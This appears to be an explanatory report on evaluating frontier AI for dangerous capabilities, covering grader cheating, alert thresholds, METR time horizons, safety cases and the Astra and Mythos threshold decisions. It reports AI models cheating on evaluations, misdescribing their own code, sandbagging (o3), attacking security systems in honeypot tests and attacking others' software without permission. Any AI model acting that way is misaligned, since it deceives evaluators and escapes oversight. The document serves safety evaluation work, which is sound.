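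Evaluators have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote. When peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader seem wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

Evaluators may also need to recheck old results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, built a tool that uses AI to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Such a search can find problems in scores that people already rely on, if the evaluator kept the full transcripts.

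An evaluator who finds cheating must decide how to score it. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and reviewers find that it cheated in 12 runs, including five of the successes. Counting those five as failures lowers the score to 35%. But the model might have been able to succeed honestly in all 12, which would have raised its score to 47%. An evaluator who wants to argue that the model is safe should use the higher figure or, better, remove the opportunity to cheat and repeat the 12 runs.

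These checks take time, and outside evaluators are often under pressure to finish quickly. AISI warns that cheating can, in the worst case, invalidate an evaluation entirely, and says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

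## Estimating how soon a safe result will expire

Even an accurate result goes out of date, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model and its developer may already be training a stronger successor. A reassuring result therefore needs an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without testing again. Evaluators have to estimate how far the model is below the threshold and how quickly the gap is closing, then set the date early enough to leave time for testing again and adding safeguards.

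### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, the level it considers dangerous. It sets the threshold low enough to flag when a model may reach the Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer".

Suppose the danger level is a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, scores rise by five points a month, and the next assessment is four months away. The alert should be set at 40%, because scores would rise 20 points before that assessment. A model that scores 45% is still below the danger level, but at that pace would reach it in three months, a month before it is tested again.

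When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the danger level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. If the model is still far from dangerous, Google may change the threshold. It may also test more often or adjust the threshold if faster progress has made the margin too small. This flexibility helps because early thresholds are partly guesswork. But outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change to judge whether Google had corrected a mistake or dismissed a valid warning.

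The margin also has to cover improvements that other people make. Google tries to test each model with the tools and extra computing that others will probably add. It treats AI research differently because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that area than it does. For the AI research threshold, Google can also look at how much its models speed up its own work.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have increased materially and in a way that could undermine the earlier case for release. Because this schedule depends on Google's own changes to the model, the safety margin must cover any improvements outsiders make, or Google's monitoring after release must detect them.

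### Anthropic's earlier rules for retesting

Until 2026, Anthropic had fixed rules for when to test again. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, it required a full assessment if a model's results on automated tests had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last model it fully assessed. It also required one after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, which it counted in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them.

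If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in the earlier illustration of Anthropic's AI research threshold, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month rule would apply first. If progress were twice as fast, the same increase would take only 3.8 months, and the compute rule would apply first. A compute rule adjusts to the pace of progress, while a calendar rule needs an interval short enough for the fastest progress the developer expects.

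In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The margin therefore covered ordinary progress by outsiders but not an unexpected breakthrough.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced these rules with a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders can more easily check whether a report appeared on time than whether a model's effective compute had increased fourfold. However, six months may be too long at the current rate of progress.

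### How METR measures time horizons

To estimate an expiry date, evaluators need a measure that can show both a model's current ability and its rate of improvement. The best-known one is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

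p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 50%.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 27 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

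A model can also succeed at tasks well beyond its horizon. If β is 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 5.4 hours and about 18% of tasks that take 160 hours. If attackers can choose among many targets, an evaluator may want to define the danger level using a success rate well below 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

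METR needed new tasks because models had become too good at the old ones. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

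### How reliable the figures are

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's benchmark for its unrealistic tasks and its small, biased sample of human testers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is less affected because an error that applies equally to every task shifts all the models' horizons together. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

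The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder for an AI system at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate calculated partly from the easier range may be too high for longer tasks.

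The figures are least useful outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ greatly from field to field. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when METR judges the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose correctness is harder to check.

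METR's November results included new AI evaluations designed by models, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An evaluator worried about a novice growing a virus therefore cannot assume that the danger doubles every 3.6 months. The evaluator would need a trend in laboratory results, and a human trial that takes months gives only one data point.

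### Working out an expiry date

Suppose an evaluator decides that a model becomes dangerous when it has a 160-hour horizon on cyber tasks, equal to four working weeks for a skilled attacker. This level is invented, and the example assumes that METR's trend applies to those tasks. If the current horizon is H, the danger level is L and the horizon doubles every D months, the time left is:

T = D × log₂(L/H)

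With a horizon of 27 hours, this gives 3.6 × log₂(160/27), or about 9.2 months.

But 27 hours is only what METR got the models to do. If others can double the measured horizon, the starting point is 54 hours, and the time left falls to about 5.6 months. An evaluator who tests every six months would then run the next test about 11 days after the safe result had expired.

To find the alert threshold, the evaluator divides the danger level by the growth factor expected before the next test, then halves the result to allow for better elicitation. For a six-month cycle, the threshold is about 25 hours, which the model has already exceeded.

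| Time until the next result | Expected growth in the horizon | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 66 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 45 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 25 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 21 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 hours |

The seven-month row covers six months between tests and one month to run the next test and add safeguards. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks for the testing alone. If the evaluator switched to a three-month cycle, the 27-hour model would still be below the alert threshold, but the evaluator would have to run twice as many tests.

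These thresholds are less precise than they look. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the 5.6 months by about half a month, but if the horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the time left could be anywhere from 1.3 to 10 months. Much of this error cancels out if the evaluator used the same human testers to set the danger level, because both numbers would be wrong in the same direction, but not if the 160 hours came from a separate estimate of how long a real attack takes.

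The shape of the curve matters more for distant forecasts. In a January note, METR (2026) discusses an argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the model reaches the danger level after 5.4 months instead of 5.6. Over three years, a constant doubling time would multiply the horizon by about 1,000, while a shrinking one would make it infinite. A trend can therefore be useful for scheduling the next test but of little use for planning several years ahead.

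The danger might also arise before any single agent has a 160-hour horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that people can often break a month-long project into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might make progress on much longer projects, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on. An evaluator could test this by giving a team of agents a harmless project of about 160 hours.

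### Forecasting from benchmarks and smaller models

Many abilities have no time horizon, but evaluators may have scores from a series of models on the same benchmark. Extending a straight line through those scores usually gives a poor forecast. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% between one model and the next. If it keeps gaining two points each time, it will reach 14% after five more models. If the odds of success instead keep roughly doubling with each model, the score will reach about 60% after those five models.

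Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that one reason for making forecasts that were too low was not fully appreciating that a rise in score from 2% to 4% could represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasting from past growth still assumes that the growth will continue and that the remaining questions are not hard in some new way. Even if the forecast is right, the evaluator has to work out separately what the score means for real danger.

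A developer can also get a warning before a dangerous model exists by forecasting from smaller ones. It trains several small models with the same methods, plots their results against the computing power used, and extends the line to the large model it plans to build. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described how it predicted the model's success on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were fairly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a separate task where larger models had been getting worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

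Extrapolating from small models to a large one assumes that they differ only in size. New training data, a different kind of post-training or better tools can all break that assumption. Extrapolation also can't predict that the large model will have an ability that every small model lacks, because a line fitted to scores of zero stays at zero.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A safe result can also expire because more people use the model, even if the model itself doesn't change. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 test conversations, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 300,000 dangerous answers.

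Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a way to narrow this range in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful output. The estimate can be tiny, so a query can be informative even if the output never appears in the test. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as they add queries, and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in real use.

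In a simplified example, the riskiest of 1,000 queries might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 10,000 a one-in-100,000 chance. If the highest probability keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10 million will have a 1% chance. Small errors in this growth rate compound, though. If the probability rose twentyfold at each step after the first 10,000 queries, the chance would be 8% instead, and if it rose fivefold, about 0.1%.

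Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast harmful outputs, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method relies on real queries resembling the test queries. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary customers over a short period, but attackers look for queries that nobody tested, and one published jailbreak can change what thousands of people ask.

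### How accurate past forecasts were

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
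| Most forecasters, on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey, on solving a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's but still far too low. The least accurate forecasts came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme.

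A safety margin based on the typical forecast would therefore have been too small. But these errors are weak evidence that the next set of forecasts will also be too low. The errors are not independent, because all these forecasts covered the same period of unusually rapid progress, and Todd chose which ones to score.

Forecasters can overcorrect too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours because the result for Claude Opus 4.6 made the first one seem much too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks, but at the current rate, going from 27 hours to 100 would take almost seven months.

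The trend in public models may also lag behind the models developers have internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

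METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. If that help keeps growing, the doubling time will keep shrinking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Evidence for a single doubling in speed can't support a claim that strong, but even one more doubling in speed would halve the time left in the 160-hour example, from 5.6 months to 2.8.

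### When progress comes in jumps

A trend describes average progress, but a new model can be far above it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding them.

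At a doubling time of 3.6 months, seven months of progress multiplies a horizon by about 3.8. A jump of that size would take the model in the example from 54 hours to about 208, past the danger level of 160, and a developer that had expected steady progress to take 5.6 months to reach that level would have no time left. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI used different tests.

Some jumps result partly from how evaluators measure success. The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, has 32 steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step and the steps are independent, it will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. That rises to about 19% if the chance per step is 95%, and to about 52% if it is 98%. An evaluator who counts only completed attacks would see a sudden leap, even though the agent's success on individual steps had improved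 steadily.

A margin that covers both six months of steady growth and a seven-month jump would set the alert in the example at about 6.5 hours. The best public models passed that level long ago, so the alert would already have gone off and could not warn of anything new. It is better to test whenever the model changes, including at checkpoints during training, and to run scheduled tests only as a backup.

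More frequent testing reduces the chance that a jump in capability goes unnoticed, but a single new checkpoint could still go from below the alert level to above the danger level, and no retesting schedule can give advance warning of that. The developer would need working safeguards before it tests the checkpoint, and would need to keep the checkpoint away from users and most of its own staff until the results are in.

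## Turning results into a decision

When testing ends, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators may conclude that it clearly hasn't, that it has, or that they can't rule it out. The same scores can lead to different verdicts, depending on how much proof the developer requires and whether the burden of proof is on those who say the model has crossed the threshold or those who say it hasn't.

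### What evidence each verdict needs

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds in at least 30% of runs on a set of hacking tasks. The developer tests three models in 50 runs each.

| Successes | Score | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 6% | 1% to 17% | Clearly below, if the test itself is sound |
| 12 of 50 | 24% | 13% to 38% | Cannot rule out |
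| 25 of 50 | 50% | 36% to 64% | Reached |

The model with 12 successes scored below the danger level, but its true success rate could easily be above that level. If the developer has to prove the model is safe, the developer must treat it as dangerous. If someone else has to prove the model is dangerous, the developer can treat it like the one with three successes.

The intervals account only for chance. To conclude that a model is clearly below a threshold, evaluators also need evidence that the tasks represent the threat, that they drew out the model's full ability, and that nobody will soon get much better results from it. They need less evidence to conclude that a model has reached the threshold, because an attack that works is dangerous even if the testers' prompts were poor. They still have to check that the model didn't cheat and that the test was about as hard as the real attack.

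Evaluators may be unable to rule out danger because the score is close to the threshold, in which case more runs may settle the question. The test may also be too easy to rule it out, as when Anthropic's models passed most of the company's quick biology tests. Evaluators then need a harder test, because more runs of the same one won't help.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the developer should have to show that a model is safe, but the developer usually also judges whether it has done so. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation, which would mean that a developer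 had to convince someone who does not profit from the release.

### How an inability argument works

Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is an argument its writer must be able to defend. Reassuring test scores become a safety case only when someone explains why they mean the system is safe.

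*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe and compares them to reasons a diamond will not be stolen. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability (inability), as an infant lacks the ability to steal the diamond. It can argue that restrictions would stop the model from causing harm (control), as jail would stop a robber, or that the model would not cause harm even if it could (trustworthiness), like a person who could steal the diamond but wouldn't. It can also cite a credible AI adviser's judgment that the model is safe (deference), as one might rely on the head of the security service to say that the diamond is secure. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought AI systems were far from credible enough for deference.

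In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to write an inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood type of safety argument, and because developers were already relying on it, often without saying so. The developer starts with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims that evidence can support.

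Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of step, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one claim for each kind of attack, and works only if the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with an easier one, such as replacing "the model cannot find flaws in a power company's software" with "the model fails these 50 tasks". This works only if the tasks are a good stand-in for the real software. The developer also has to defend these assumptions and list the "defeaters", which are reasons the conclusion might be wrong even if the evidence is accurate.

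The template treats familiar attacks differently from new kinds that AI might make possible. A developer can list and test for familiar attacks, but it cannot write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot take an open-weight model offline.

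For familiar attacks, the developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest threats, because a model that can't enable a basic attack probably can't enable a sophisticated one. This inference can fail when attackers differ in skill, since a model that is little use to an amateur could still help an expert who is stuck on one step.

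### A small cyber example

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model through its own service. The developer argues that the model will not help an amateur with good computer skills but no security training break into a water company's network. In the template's terms, the model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone at the start of a security career.

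The developer defines the threat as one amateur with $10,000 and three months. It tests the model on 50 capture-the-flag tasks, some about finding flaws and others about exploiting them. These tasks are easier than the real attack because every task has a solution, the right tools are already there, and nobody is defending the network. Amateurs using only the internet solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%, so the developer sets the danger level at 40%.

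The evaluators test a helpful-only version of the model as an agent, with good tools, repeated attempts and the kind of hints an amateur could give. It solves six tasks, or 12%. A second team works on it for a week and cannot raise the score by more than a few points. The developer then adds its margins:

| Step | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 12% |
| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 24% |
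| Plus six points for better elicitation by others | 30% |
| Plus one point a month until the next test in six months | 36% |
| Danger level | 40% |

The final estimate is four points below the danger level, so the developer concludes that the model is clearly below the threshold. But this conclusion depends on the developer's claims about the threat, the tasks, the elicitation and the later gains all being correct.

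If the real threat is a criminal gang with an experienced hacker, the comparison with apprentices is irrelevant. The hacker may need help with only one difficult step, and an average over 50 tasks could hide the model's skill at that step.

The tasks may also be harder than the real attack in some way the developer overlooked. If many water companies use old software and default passwords, a model could fail most of the tasks and still help someone break into a real network. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks because its model does badly on them. They suggest asking outsiders to check the choice of tasks.

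The elicitation claim fails if a third team builds a better scaffold and the model solves 17 tasks instead of six. The score is then 34%, and the confidence interval extends to 49% before the developer adds any margin. The claim would also fail if the model had been sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models, but OpenAI's o3 has since deliberately underperformed in a test that gave it a reason to.

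Finally, other people's improvements may add three points a month instead of one. The estimate would then pass 40% after a little over three months, well before the next test.

If any of these failures occurred, the developer could no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, though the failure would not prove that it is. The developer would then have to find better evidence or add safeguards.

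Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that future safety cases could assign probabilities. If the developer is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four are true. To be 96% sure of all four, it would need to be 99% sure of each. Few evaluators could justify being 99% sure that, for example, nobody will find a much better scaffold in the next six months.

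### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about release. Waiting until then is too late if a model can cause harm during development, as OpenAI's research model did in the Hugging Face incident. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI therefore applied the idea to reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI's guidelines on AI training safety require safety documentation to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to Bu's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Under the guidelines, staff should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. If nobody acknowledges an important alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

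Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report". The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately start pausing all affected runs.

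The vetoes make it less likely that a flawed case will get through, but they also increase the chance that a sound one will be rejected. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a flawed case 60% of the time and wrongly reject a sound one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one will reject a flawed case 94% of the time and a sound case 27% of the time. Three executives at one company who read the same documents will share some blind spots, so they will probably catch fewer than 94% of flawed cases. The dissent report may help by giving them an argument that the training team did not write.

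All of these reviewers work for OpenAI, and Bu reports that the company was still putting the guidelines into practice. But the guidelines give internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, and they require that auditors get enough access to check that the arguments are sound.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI used two of the three verdicts on the same model within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

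In response to the August verdict, OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Some of the evidence came from a rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which used 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI could not rely on Astra's perfect score on the original benchmark because the answers might have been in the training data. On the rebuilt version, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.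 It also found two unreported flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

The most serious evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran when the browser opened a web page file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

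These results show that Astra could do something very dangerous, and they would hold even if OpenAI's elicitation was weak. However, OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. It also didn't say how much the experts helped. The threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention", but the September announcement described Astra as working without a person guiding each step, which is less strict. OpenAI therefore had to use some judgement to reach its verdict from the published evidence. AISI's later results on Zero Energy, where Astra broke into the network in every run it completed, make that judgement look sound.

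After this verdict, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked the ability to do harm, and had to rely on control and trustworthiness instead. On jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once in five attempts, so OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

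To test whether Astra would misuse its skills on its own, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such planted opportunities, called honeypots, can reveal misbehaviour but cannot prove that a model will always behave well. AISI's simulations in the same month supported their caution, because Astra attacked other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

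OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release but limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

### Anthropic's decision about AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do.

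Anthropic's policy lets the company rely on either an observed or an expected doubling in the rate of progress. The company must also think that progress would probably become even faster if the trend continued.

Five days before the filing, METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold speedup. It had also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. The estimate fits Anthropic's verdict but does not prove it, because the uncertainty range includes figures well below a doubling. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities as a whole. Its baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires comparison with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

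Anthropic has a good reason to rely on expectations here. If the pace of progress has doubled and the company spends six months confirming it, its models will have improved by as much as they once did in a year, and the safeguards would come after the models that needed them. OpenAI could wait for Astra to produce a working attack because it could run the test in a contained environment, but Anthropic has no contained way to test a whole company speeding up.

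The drawback of relying on a forecast is that outsiders can't check it as easily as an exploit. Another company with the same data could predict slower growth and declare its model below the threshold, and nobody could show it was wrong until later. Anthropic's decision is more credible because it went against the company's immediate interests, but a forecast that a model will stay below a threshold would deserve more suspicion.

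Crossing this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those records for problems. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They say a developer should be able to argue strongly that even states and malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, so evaluators should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

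### Why Mythos 5.2 stayed below the biology threshold

In the same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold for known weapons.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do everything from designing a weapon to deploying it without such a specialist.

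It is hard to gather direct evidence that a model is below this threshold. Evaluators can't safely ask a team to develop a new weapon, and few people are qualified to judge whether a model's advice is as good as a leading specialist's. Evaluators can test parts of the work, but a model that fails at one part today may need only a modest improvement to complete the whole. In a November review of Mythos 5.2, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict but doubted that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Even if the verdict is right about Mythos 5.2, it may offer little reassurance about its successor.

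### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

A developer that has to choose under uncertainty can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

p > R / (M + R)

If failing to restrict a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict the model whenever p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 1%. If it would be only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. So when the possible harm is catastrophic, a finding that evaluators "cannot rule out" danger can justify safeguards even if the model is probably safe.

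Nobody can estimate these losses precisely. A developer loses revenue when it restricts a harmless model, but most of the harm from missing a dangerous one falls on everyone else. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will restrict too few models. This is a strong argument for having somebody else judge the evidence, or at least for making the developer prove that its model is safe.

Restrictions can hurt the public too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense. If attackers already have a similar model, delaying defenders could increase the total risk. If a company often raises false alarms, its staff and customers may also take later warnings less seriously.

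The developer can make a false alarm less harmful by choosing temporary or partial restrictions. OpenAI's August verdict on Astra stood for less than four weeks before better evidence replaced it. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, the main harm would have been a few weeks of slower development and some unnecessary security work. If OpenAI had instead wrongly waited for certainty, it would have spent those weeks running one of the world's most capable hacking systems under weaker controls. The case for acting before certainty is weaker when a restriction lasts for years or no test could end it.

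### Can evaluations establish safety?

Barnett and Thiergart think developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to ensure that AI systems are safe. They argue that safety cases often depend on two doubtful premises: that a model which doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm, and that evaluators will see warning signs before dangerous abilities appear.

They object to the first premise partly because of the familiar problem of elicitation, but they add that a model can learn while it works. It might fail every part of a task in testing, then learn what it needs from documents or its own mistakes during a longer attempt. Evaluators may also not think to test for the ability that matters. For example, a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify biological threats that no human expert would.

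The second premise is that easier abilities appear well before dangerous ones. Google's alert thresholds depend on this. But the gap may be shorter than the developer expects, or one improvement may produce both kinds of ability at once. For example, a better scaffold could help a model with both easy and difficult hacking tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for systems that might act against their operators. If the danger is human misuse, a developer can test a finished model and decide not to release it. A misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal use, before the developer decides whether to release it.

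Experience since 2024 supports part of this case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

OpenAI took this as support for introducing models gradually and learning from real use. That is a reasonable reply when failures are small and the developer can reverse them, but it does not address the objection when a failure kills many people or the model's weights are already public.

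Another response is to set thresholds low enough to allow for what testers miss. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, accepts that no team can draw out everything the whole internet will find after release. Evaluators therefore have to set thresholds that assume others will get more out of the model than they did. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds for this reason. It is hard to decide how conservative to be. METR's gain of eight points would have fitted within many safety margins, but the gain from Naptime would have far exceeded most of them.

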